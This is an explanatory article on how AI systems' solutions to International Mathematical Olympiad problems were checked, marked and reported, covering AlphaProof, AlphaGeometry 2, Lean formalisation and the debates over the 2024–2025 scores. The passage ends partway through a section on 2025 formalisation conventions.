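# AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad: how the solutions were checked, marked and reported

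## How the Olympiad is marked, and two ways a machine can answer

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. It began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. Each country now sends up to six contestants under 20. The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew a record 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team.

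Since 2024, AI developers have run their systems on the same Olympiad problems as the contestants and published the scores. Only human contestants receive medals, so the most a system can earn is a gold-level score, which is a total at or above that year's gold threshold. To interpret such a score, a reader needs to know how the contest awards marks and what kind of answer the system gave.

### Six problems and a moving threshold

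Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each paper. They may bring only pens, rulers and compasses, not books, tables, calculators or computers. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some ask for a proof of a given claim, while others, called "determine" problems, ask for a value or a set of objects and a proof that the answer is right. According to the IMO's summary, the planned order of difficulty is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, are usually the hardest. Each problem is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42.

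The Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, sets the medal thresholds after the marking, so no fixed score earns a medal. It chooses them so that about half the contestants receive a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Awarding medals to more than half requires a two-thirds majority of the Jury. According to Joseph Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, the Jury began in 2015 to vote on charts that showed the number of medals but hid the corresponding scores, to make self-interested voting less likely. In 2026 it awarded 55 gold medals, 105 silver and 189 bronze, a total of 349, which was 16 more than half the number of contestants.

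The thresholds vary a good deal with the difficulty of the paper. The figures below come from IMO's *Results* and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 23 |
| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A contestant who solves four problems completely and scores nothing on the other two gets 28 points. That total earned gold in 2021, bronze in 2022 and silver in every year since. A single point can decide the medal. In 2026, one British contestant solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 completely, scored one point on problem 6, and won gold with 29. Three teammates scored 22, one point short of silver.

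### How coordinators arrive at a mark

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. The host organisation appoints a Chief Coordinator and, for each problem, a Problem Captain with a group of coordinators. Evan Chen coordinated one problem in 2024 and one in 2025, and describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025).

Marking starts with the coordinators trying the problem themselves. They then compare the possible solutions and draft a marking scheme, the list of what earns or loses points on that problem. The Jury has to approve the scheme before the contest, so they draft it without seeing any students' scripts. In Chen's 2024 problem, a snail must cross a grid of 2,024 rows with a hidden monster in every row but the first and last, and contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The first draft of the scheme took most of a day. The work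 was manageable because the team could more or less classify every strategy that uses the fewest attempts, which let them plan for solutions nobody had yet written. The scheme had items A to K, but only two mattered for almost all scripts. Item G gave one point for the idea that settles the easier case, and item H gave one point for the idea behind the harder case. The coordinators settled on a wording that Chen calls clumsy and long-winded, but mathematically airtight.

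Team leaders and coordinators then read the scripts independently, both using the approved scheme. Chen read from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning, for meetings that began the next day. Two coordinators meet representatives of one country at a time, normally the leader and deputy leader. The leaders make the best honest case for their students, and the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. If the two sides agree, they sign the score. Otherwise, the dispute goes to the Problem Captain, then to the Chief Coordinator and, as a last resort, to the Jury. No dispute came close to reaching the Jury in 2024, but Chen spent several meetings mostly explaining to leaders how the scheme defined items G and H.

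Scores out of 7 traditionally depend mainly on whether the contestant solved or nearly solved the problem, not on the percentage of the work completed. *Against exploitable rubrics* (Chen, 2024) gives the traditional meanings: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny slip the contestant could have repaired, 5 for a small gap away from the heart of the argument, 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for significant progress, and 0 for special cases and busy work, however long. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. The points for separate parts of a solution don't always sum to the total. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), a manual for a different contest, the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, describes two-part problems on which either half alone earns 2 points and both together earn 7. This is meant to make a contestant's total reflect the number of problems solved. According to Chen, IMO marking schemes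 have moved towards adding up the points for each part, which usually gives more credit for partial work.

Even so, marks cluster at the two ends of the scale. Myers's *International Mathematical Olympiad 2005 (Merida, Mexico) Scores* tabulates all 3,078 marks that coordinators gave that year. Of these, 1,429 were zeros and 790 were sevens, together 72% of the total, and only 5% fell between 3 and 6.

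### Why an outside marker can only approximate

The IMO does not publish its marking schemes. Chen believes they are meant to stay internal, and so deliberately keeps even the description of items G and H vague. A former medallist or an experienced coach can therefore judge whether a solution is a proof, but has to guess how many points to deduct for whatever is missing.

A public marking scheme shows how hard that guess is. A problem from the 2021 US Ersatz Math Olympiad asks for all positive integers *n* such that 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 has exactly *n* positive divisors. The correct list of answers alone earns 0 points. On one route to the solution, showing that a certain factor must be a perfect square earns 2 points, and reaching the next milestone brings the total to 3. An otherwise complete solution loses a point if it never mentions that the listed numbers work. An expert who had not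 read the scheme might well rank these scripts correctly but give them the wrong marks. Borrowing another contest's habits would not help much, since Chen finds that the amount of partial credit given varies dramatically between competitions. American contests are among those that give the least, and the IMO gives more.

The marking scheme does not cover every case either. In 2025 Chen coordinated problem 3 and met several situations that the scheme did not cover. Some students had proved a key fact only under an extra assumption. Others had used the right method but got the wrong final constant because of a small, easily fixed slip, or had given an example that failed at only one value. The coordinators had also spent a long time arguing over a deduction that, as far as Chen recalls, never came up. The scheme was harsh, and several times Chen had to fetch the Problem Captain to assure a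 leader that it really was that strict. An outsider marking a solution does not have the captain's rulings on unusual cases or other scripts to compare it with.

This matters mostly for flawed or unfinished solutions. Any competent marker should give a complete, clear proof 7, and the official mark would very probably be the same. The more gaps a proof has, the less certain it is that an unofficial mark would match the official one. A volunteer grader at the 2025 contest extended the point to official markers in *IMO 2025* (2025), writing that asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is very different from having a script marked through the channels that the whole marking team endorses.

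### Answers in prose

An informal solution is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, the kind that contestants write. A marker has to judge whether each step follows, whether the cases cover every possibility, and whether a skipped step is routine or the hard part of the problem.

One example is the 2025 problem that Chen coordinated, which concerns functions *f* from the positive integers to the positive integers such that *f*(*a*) divides *b*<sup>*a*</sup> − *f*(*b*)<sup>*f*(*a*)</sup> for all *a* and *b*. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reprints part of a solution by a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The passage has to show that, in one of the two main cases, no odd prime divides any value of *f*. In full, the argument starts by supposing that an odd prime *r* divides *f*(*n*). Setting *a* = *n* and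 *b* = *r* in the condition shows that *f*(*n*), and therefore *r*, divides *r*<sup>*n*</sup> − *f*(*r*)<sup>*f*(*n*)</sup>. An earlier step gave *f*(*r*) = 1, so *r* divides *r*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. But *r* also divides *r*<sup>*n*</sup>, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible.

The reasoning is sound, but the model wrote it in clipped notes, with private labels for earlier observations, and included a true remark (that *r* divides *n*) that the argument never uses. A marker has to work out what the labels refer to and see that the unused remark does no harm. More importantly, the marker has to check that the earlier step proved *f*(*r*) = 1 for every odd prime. Chen mentions this problem in the students' scripts, where it matters whether a claim covers some prime, all sufficiently large primes, or all odd primes. If the earlier step had covered only large primes, the later one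 would have had a gap, and someone would have had to decide how many marks to deduct.

Mathematicians have well-developed criteria for such decisions, as Epoch AI observes, but no mechanical procedure applies them to prose. A language model can do the marking, but its verdict is also a judgement and can be wrong.

### Answers in Lean

A formal solution is a proof written in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Nearly all formal IMO results use the proof assistant Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that users can build on. The following Lean proof shows that, for any natural numbers *m* and *n*, if *n* is even then *m* × *n* is even. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* works through the same example in an older version of Lean.

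```lean
example : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk]; ring
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement, which translates the claim into Lean. The three lines beneath it are the proof. Mathlib defines an even number as one of the form *k* + *k*, so the `rintro` line takes the assumption that *n* is even and extracts a number *k* and the fact, labelled `hk`, that *n* = *k* + *k*. The `use` line gives *m* × *k* as half of *m* × *n*. The last line shows that *m* × *n* equals *m* × *k* + *m* × *k*, using `rw` to replace *n* with *k* + *k* and `ring` to finish the algebra.

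Commands such as `ring` are small programs that construct a detailed proof in the background. Lean then passes that proof to its kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. If a bug in `ring` produced a faulty argument, the kernel should reject it. A proof doesn't have to be elegant to pass, and nobody has to follow its reasoning to trust the result.

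In an unfinished proof, `sorry` can stand in for a missing part. If it replaced the last line above, Lean would print a warning but still compile the file. `sorry` relies on a special axiom that can prove anything and that, according to the Lean manual, does not belong in finished proofs. A reader therefore needs to know more about a file than whether it compiles.

The kernel also cannot check whether the problem was translated correctly. As the Lean manual notes, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. If a translator carelessly listed "*m* × *n* is even" among the assumptions, the kernel would accept a trivial one-line proof.

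If the formal statement is faithful, a formal solution normally scores 7 or 0, because the kernel either accepts the whole proof or rejects it. An accepted proof cannot omit a case, and it must show that the answers work if the statement requires this, so the usual reasons for docking a point do not apply. An unfinished proof is rejected even if it contains every difficult idea in the problem. A human could read it and award partial marks, but would then need a marking scheme again, with all the guesswork described above. The lack of partial marks is a handicap for totals near a threshold. A system that solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the 2026 paper in Lean and failed on the other two would have 28 points, while the British gold medallist with the same four solutions had 29.

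### Four choices behind a reported score

The Olympiad's regulations set out how contestants receive the problems and how their solutions are marked. When a machine attempts the problems, someone has to make these decisions anew, and four of them affect every score that a developer reports.

The Jury approves each translation that contestants receive. A system that writes prose can use the official English text unchanged. For a system that works in Lean, a person or a program must first translate the problem into a formal statement. If the problem asks for an answer to be determined, they must also decide how to state it without giving that answer away.

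A contestant works alone for four and a half hours, whereas the developer of an AI system chooses how long it runs, how many computers it uses, and whether it can search the web, execute code or call other programs.

A contestant hands in one set of answer sheets, but a developer can have the system produce many attempts and submit only the one judged best, which is called best-of-*n* selection. If a system solves a given problem once in every twenty tries on average, 32 independent tries will include at least one correct solution about 81% of the time. If the solutions are written in Lean, its kernel can identify a correct one with very little computation. Choosing among prose solutions requires a judge, either a person or a model, and a person who picks out the good proof has contributed to the result.

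Possible markers of an AI's solutions include the IMO's own coordinators working through the official process, individual coordinators consulted by a company, outside experts with their own marking scheme, another language model, and the Lean kernel. The volunteer grader in *IMO 2025* wanted an arbiter from outside the AI companies to set and publish the conditions of such tests.

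## 2019 to 2024: the Grand Challenge and the silver-level score of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Some researchers tried to set the conditions for testing AI on IMO problems years before any system could do well on them. Their attempt became public in September 2019, when de Moura, the creator of Lean, posted a link to it on the Lean users' chat forum (*IMO Grand Challenge*, 2019).

### What would count as success

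The IMO Grand Challenge project page called for an AI that could win a gold medal. It proposed a formal-to-formal test, in which the system receives each problem as a Lean statement and must return a Lean proof. Lean's kernel had to be able to check each proof within ten minutes, roughly the time the organisers thought a human judge spends on a human solution. There was no partial credit. Like the contestants, the system had four and a half hours for each set of three problems, but it could use any amount of computing power. It could not query the internet, and its developers had to release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

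Lean users began to question these rules at once in *F2F*, a discussion opened by Commelin (2019). Daniel Selsam, who spoke for the project there, explained that the organisers wanted everyone to agree on the scoring beforehand and feared controversy after the test if human judges decided the result. The ten-minute limit on checking was also meant to limit how low-level a proof could be. Selsam worried that an elaborate decision procedure might reach gold with incomprehensible low-level proofs, which he would have considered "more a quirk of the test than progress in AI". He at first also wanted to restrict systems to background results that contestants may cite, but within two weeks he accepted the use of all of Mathlib.

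Other details were still undecided in May 2020, when Rute (2020) asked in *Is this happening in 2020?* which version of Lean the contest would use and whether a system would ever have to supply an answer as well as a proof. That September, Shin (2020) asked in *Non-F2F format* how much more science might learn from a test with problems and solutions in ordinary language, but acknowledged that such a test would bring back the subjectivity of human judges. The organisers never turned their preliminary proposal into official rules.

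In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets introduced a second definition of success when it set up the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund. Under the terms in XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, $5 million goes to the first publicly shared model that enters an approved competition and performs at a standard equivalent to an IMO gold medal. Up to $5 million more is for smaller contests that reward progress toward that standard, and XTX Markets (2024) opened the first of these, worth $1.048 million, in April 2024. Like the Grand Challenge, the prize required that other people be able to use the winning system. It did not require Lean, although de Moura later joined its advisory committee.

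### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

Google DeepMind achieved the first medal-level score in July 2024 with two systems, AlphaProof for problems stated in Lean and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. The fullest account of AlphaProof is *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a reward for good outcomes. AlphaProof applies it to Lean much as earlier DeepMind programs applied it to board games. The board position corresponds to the state of an unfinished proof, which consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain. A move corresponds to a tactic, a command such as `use` or `ring` in the proof about even numbers above. Lean runs the command and either rejects it or returns a new state. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a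 complete proof or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic subtracts one point from the reward, so a shorter proof scores higher.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. AlphaProof then counts only the longest branch, so a proof with branches of three and eight tactics counts as eight. According to Hubert and colleagues, this encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

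A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. These guide a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. At a state *s*, the search follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · *π*(*a* | *s*)<sup>1/*τ*</sup> · √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1).

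Here *Q* measures how close the tactic seems to bring the proof to completion. If the search estimates that *T* steps remain, *Q* is *γ*<sup>*T*−1</sup>, where *γ* is a discount factor, so *Q* falls as *T* grows. The network's probability for the tactic is *π*, and *τ* adjusts how strongly the search favours the most likely tactics. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has already followed the tactic, and the sum runs over all tactics tried at that state. The weight *c*(*s*) grows slowly with the number of visits. The second term favours tactics to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When a goal has split into several parts, the search replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q* and works first on the part that looks hardest. It also samples more tactics from the network at states it visits often, because a Lean proof, unlike a chess position, has no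 short list of legal moves.

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. The main training stage needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. The Grand Challenge team had faced a similar shortage and wanted mathematicians to write detailed formal proofs of past IMO problems, from which it could distil general strategies (Quanta Magazine, 2020). DeepMind needed only the problems, because AlphaProof would search for the proofs itself. A specially trained version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from prose into about 80 million Lean statements, producing several versions of each.

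Many of these translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 IMO problems, the translator produced a correct statement 60% of the time, but only a third of the time in combinatorics. The errors did little harm to training, since a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean checked every result, and the network learned from the successes. This training stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) running for 20 days. Translation took about 100,000 more TPU-days.

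For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. Gemini generates variants of the Lean statement, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and then variants of those, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network trains on these together with the original, so that learning from easier versions can help it solve the real problem. This solves many more problems but takes far more computation. On formal-imo, a benchmark of 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two TPU-minutes per problem, 44% with 12 TPU-hours, and 58% with 500 TPU-days of training on variants. With variant training, it solved about three-quarters of the number theory and algebra problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. The version that attempted the 2024 contest used similar methods, and it solved the algebra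 and number theory problems but neither combinatorics problem.

The standard Lean program checks each finished proof again, and a separate command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms. A proof containing `sorry` would fail the axiom check.

### Geometry without Lean

In 2024 Mathlib lacked much of school geometry, including incircles and congruence, so it was impractical even for experts to state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean. DeepMind had a separate system for these problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), published that January, presented the original AlphaGeometry, which combines two programs. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to a diagram and derives every fact it can. If the required conclusion is not among them, a language model proposes an extra point and the engine tries again. The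 model learned to do this without human proofs, from 100 million theorems that the engine had derived from random diagrams. On 30 past IMO problems, the engine alone solved 14, the two programs together solved 25, and the best earlier method solved 10.

AlphaGeometry 2 has a faster engine, a larger model based on Gemini, and several parallel searches that share the facts they prove. The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which the first version could not. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to prove that the intersection *X* of lines *a* and *b* lies on a certain circle. The model can introduce a second point *X′* where *a* meets the circle. If the engine shows that *X′* also lies on *b*, then *X* and *X′* must be the same point, so *X* lies on the circle.

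The new version can also state more kinds of problem. Its language covers 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. One addition lets it express equations between sums of angles, which the 2024 problem needed. Of the 50 statements that the team made from all the geometry problems of those years, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 and its predecessor 27. The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9, on a scale that counts 4 marks out of 7 as 0.57 of a problem. The paper's title refers to this comparison. Trinh and colleagues, who used the same scale, called such comparisons only approximate, because contestants work from ordinary language, not a specialised translation.

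### The six problems of 2024

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts began translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as they were released. Four of these problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and the experts left the answer blank. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, then proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. The candidates included the correct answer for all four problems.

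| Problem | Subject | Wrong answers refuted | Time to a proof | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 99% | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | 98% | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | No answer required | Unsolved | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | No answer required | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not reported | Unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | 7% | 2–3 days | 7 |

**Problem 1** asks for all real numbers *α* such that, for every positive integer *n*, the sum ⌊*α*⌋ + ⌊2*α*⌋ + … + ⌊*nα*⌋ is a multiple of *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. Wrong answers are easy to refute because a single value of *α* can be enough. For example, "all integers" is wrong because *α* = 1 and *n* = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

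**Problem 2** was to find all pairs of positive integers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b* and *b*<sup>*n*</sup> + *a* is the same for all sufficiently large *n*. Only *a* = *b* = 1 works, which is easy to guess. The proof uses remainders after division by *ab* + 1, where *ab* is equivalent to −1. Neither *a* nor *b* shares a factor with *ab* + 1, so there is an exponent *k* for which *a*<sup>*k*</sup> and *b*<sup>*k*</sup> both leave remainder 1. When *n* is one less than a multiple of *k*, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> is equivalent to 1/*a*, which is −*b*. So *ab* + 1 divides *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b* and, by the same argument, *b*<sup>*n*</sup> + *a*. This happens for arbitrarily large *n*, so *ab* + 1 divides the constant value of the greatest common divisor. It therefore also divides both numbers when *n* is a large multiple of *k*, where they leave the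 same remainders as 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*. Hence *ab* + 1 divides both *b* + 1 and *a* + 1, which forces *a* = *b* = 1.

AlphaProof found the same trick. According to the blog Lemmata, which went through the solutions in detail before the 2025 contest, AlphaProof proved the two halves in an unusual order. It first proved what would follow if *ab* + 1 divided the constant value, and then proved that *ab* + 1 does divide it.

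Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it completely. It concerns functions *f* from the rational numbers to themselves such that, for every *x* and *y*, either *f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*). Contestants had to find the greatest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take as *r* varies, for any such function. The answer is 2.

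AlphaProof's quick search refuted only 7% of the wrong answers to problem 6. A possible reason is that showing 3 is wrong requires proving that no such function ever gives more than two values, which is a large part of the whole problem. Hubert and colleagues write in their main text that AlphaProof rapidly refuted the vast majority of the wrong candidates. That is true of problems 1 and 2, but the 7% figure for problem 6 appears only in the methods section, which does not explain how the system got from the surviving candidates to the answer, 2.

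Lemmata found the proof disappointing. A human would normally begin with general facts about *f*, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the defining condition repeatedly and worked through the many resulting cases.

Problem 4, the geometry problem, was to prove that two angles in a diagram add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point *E* on the line from *B* to the centre of the inscribed circle, placed so that angle *AEB* is a right angle. This creates several pairs of similar triangles, which lead to the result. The system solved the problem in 19 seconds, not counting the time taken to translate it into the system's own language.

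**Problem 5**, which Chen coordinated, is about a snail and monsters. The experts' first attempts to translate it into Lean failed, and they still had no Lean version by the end of the first day. People find the idea of a strategy natural, but a Lean version has to define what counts as a path through the grid, what the snail knows after each failed attempt, how that knowledge determines the next path, and what it means for the whole plan to guarantee success. Gemini's suggestions included the correct answer, 3, but AlphaProof could not prove it.

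Problem 3 concerns an infinite sequence that starts with any finite list of positive integers. Each later term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Contestants had to prove that the terms in the odd positions, or those in the even positions, eventually repeat in a cycle. According to Lemmata, Thomas Hubert of the AlphaProof team said in a talk that the system had seemed close to an intermediate result that might have earned a single point. The team let it run for an extra day, without success. That point, which only a human marker could have awarded, would have brought the total to 29, the gold threshold.

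Both combinatorics problems can be solved in Lean, but the solutions are long. Joseph Myers wrote a complete Lean solution to problem 5 by November 2024. It was longer than any IMO solution then in the two main public collections. His solution to problem 3, finished about a month later, was longer still.

### Two markers and a kernel

The four solutions earned 28 points. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) described this as equivalent to the top of the silver-medal range. Gold began at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

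Before the contest, two mathematicians had agreed to judge any solutions from DeepMind by the official IMO rules. The judges were Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist and former IMO gold medallist, and Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. They gave full marks to every solved problem.

This was not official coordination, but the difference probably mattered little for complete solutions, and Lean's kernel had already accepted three of the four. The remaining question for those three was whether the Lean statements matched the official problems. Myers was unusually well placed to judge this because he had written Lean versions of all the non-geometry problems on the shortlist before the contest. Lean did not check the proof of Problem 4, which was in AlphaGeometry's language, so that problem's seven points rest on DeepMind's own engine and the two markers.

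DeepMind published the Lean proofs with the announcement. Lean users started reading them within the hour in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion opened by Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team. Floris van Doorn, one of those users, called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The solution to problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, with the whole argument in the first case and only a trivial second case. Van Doorn thought that a contestant who wrote this would probably still get full marks, because IMO markers don't deduct points for useless steps if the right ones are there too. Human experts wrote the explanatory comments in the published files.

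The reward may explain some of the style. It counts tactics, so it gives the system no reason to make any single tactic readable.

### Did hand translation help too much?

People translated the problems into formal statements, which is an obvious objection to the score. In response, Hubert and colleagues say they consulted the two judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems once they were stated formally. They add that contestants may also receive the problems in translation.

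The second reply is weak. Contestants receive problems translated from one human language to another, and DeepMind's own geometry team considers translation into a formal language much harder. Chervonyi and colleagues write that it often means reformulating the problem, and that it requires background knowledge and problem-solving skill. They call the need for manual translation a major weakness of AlphaGeometry and similar systems. When they had Gemini translate 44 past geometry problems, it got 33 right. Translation can also be slow for human experts, who needed more than a day to write Problem 5 in a formal language.

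A side experiment is better evidence in DeepMind's favour. During the contest, the team also ran its automatic translator, which produced correct statements of problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve. Someone still had to recognise that these statements were correct, but the result suggests that the three solutions did not depend on translation by hand.

Including the answers in the statements would have been a worse kind of help. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked on the day of the announcement whether this had happened. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, replied that the system had worked in "hard mode", finding the answers itself, and that otherwise "I would have been ripping the claim to shreds". Wieser confirmed that the statement had left the answer blank, and that the team had added safeguards against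 AlphaProof filling the blank with something that changed the statement's meaning.

At the time, DeepMind did not publish its Lean versions of problems 3 and 5, the two that were not solved. Readers therefore could not compare them with the originals, as they could for the solved problems, to check whether an awkward translation had made them harder. Wieser doubted that the unpublished versions offered anything beyond those that others had written.

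### Three days against four and a half hours

Buzzard raised the other main complaint three minutes after the announcement, with a smile: "Can you claim a silver medal if it took you three days". Buzzard pointed out that the students would have solved far more problems in that time. Wieser joked in reply that a medallist also has to be human and under 20, and Google was 25.

Scientific American reported that AlphaProof took more than 60 hours on some problems. It quoted a post in which Gowers wrote that contestants given that much time per problem would undoubtedly have scored higher. He added that the result was still well beyond what automatic theorem provers could do before.

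Both parts of that judgement are sound. The systems took several days to score 28, while human contestants have nine hours, so their result is not equivalent to a human silver medal. The score is still evidence that a machine could find these proofs, regardless of the time taken. Earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems, and only five contestants solved problem 6 in 2024.

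Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much computation a system used, because a developer can often shorten a run by adding chips. Hubert and colleagues report how many days the contest runs took but not how many chips they used, so a reader cannot work out the computation behind each solution. The benchmark results above, where budgets reached hundreds of TPU-days per problem, give only a rough idea.

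Under the rules proposed in 2019, the result would have scored nothing, because three of the solutions took too long and the fourth was not in Lean. The Grand Challenge also required systems to be open source, and DeepMind had not released these. The AIMO Prize likewise excluded models that their developers kept private. Because the rules demanded speed and openness as well as mathematical ability, a strict pass or fail would have hidden a large advance in mathematical ability.

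### "Silver-medal standard"

Google DeepMind worded its announcement with some care. It used "silver-medal standard" in the title and compared the score with the level of a silver medallist in the text. It also stated plainly that people translated the problems and that some solutions took up to three days. Buzzard's question shows how quickly a reader could shorten the description to "a silver medal", but some publications kept the qualification. *Scientific American* wrote of a "silver-medal level", and Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) called the performance "silver medal-worthy".

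The IMO's organisers supplied the 2024 problems, and DeepMind worked on them under its own conditions. Many accounts, even careful ones, describe a performance "at" the Olympiad, which suggests that the system took part. "Silver" is the correct label for 28 points in that year's table, but it leaves out how long the system took, how the problems were translated and how many answers it tried. A reader who sees only the headline will assume that the system worked under the same conditions as the contestants.

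### Sixteen months without a paper

DeepMind announced the result on 25 July 2024. The paper on AlphaGeometry 2 appeared in February 2025, and the one on AlphaProof on 12 November 2025, almost 16 months after the announcement.

Anyone could check the three Lean proofs from the first day, but the delay left outsiders unsure how the system had produced them. Jason Rute, who had asked about the Grand Challenge's rules in 2020, could not tell whether the system had spent the three days on one enormous search, many separate searches or further training, and he wondered whether "AlphaZero" might be "just branding". In August, another user asked about open-source attempts to reproduce the result and was told that many people were waiting for the paper. A talk by DeepMind's David Silver that autumn partly answered Rute's questions.

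Several facts relevant to the score became public only with the paper, including the freeze on training before the contest, the automatic translator's success with three problems and the 7% refutation rate for problem 6. Lemmata, working from the announcement and a talk, had estimated around 100 candidate answers, when there were 500, and thought that the correct answer to problem 5 might not have been among them.

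The paper's review of earlier work describes the IMO as still out of reach for large language models, which was out of date by the time the paper came out. Four months earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced gold-level scores from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose.

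## Early 2025: how to state the problems in Lean and mark machine attempts

The argument over how to judge such results had begun six months before those announcements. In 2024 DeepMind had written its own Lean statements of the problems, and if several developers did the same in 2025, nobody could compare their scores properly. The IMO had no official rules for AI entries. On 6 January 2025 Joseph Myers, one of the two judges of DeepMind's 2024 solutions, put forward proposals in *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, Jason Rute and other Lean users returned to the subject in June and July, when they also discussed prose solutions.

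### One problem, several faithful translations

Problem 1 of 2025 shows how much can depend on the way a translator states a problem. It concerns the triangular grid of points (*a*, *b*) with *a* and *b* positive integers and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the *x*-axis, the *y*-axis or the line *x* + *y* = 0. For each *n* ≥ 3, contestants had to find every *k* for which *n* distinct lines, exactly *k* of them sunny, can cover the grid. The answer is 0, 1 and 3.

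The difficult step is ruling out *k* = 2. Larger grids reduce to *n* = 3, which has only six points and which a person can check quickly. Two of the three lines are sunny and the third is not. If the third line runs along a side of the triangle, it leaves three points uncovered, and any two of these share a row, a column or a diagonal. Otherwise, it misses all three points on the side parallel to it. In both cases, no sunny line contains two of these three uncovered points, so two sunny lines cannot cover them.

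This argument uses only a short list of points and the lines joining them, whereas the official problem is about arbitrary lines in the real plane. In *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025), a discussion that began on 16 July, Ralph Furman wondered whether an "inherently finite or natural number based" version would be easier to solve. It probably would be, since Lean could check the six-point case by going through the possibilities. But a translator who wrote it that way would already have reduced arbitrary lines to a finite list, which is part of the contestant's job.

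Versions that keep the real plane also differ in how they define a line. In Myers's statement, in *Imo2025P1* (Myers and Zhu), a line is a one-dimensional affine subspace, Mathlib's general notion of a line in a space of any dimension. Harmonic, a company that published Lean solutions later that month, defined a line as the set of points satisfying *ax* + *by* + *c* = 0. ByteDance, which also published Lean solutions, treated vertical lines separately from lines that are graphs of functions.

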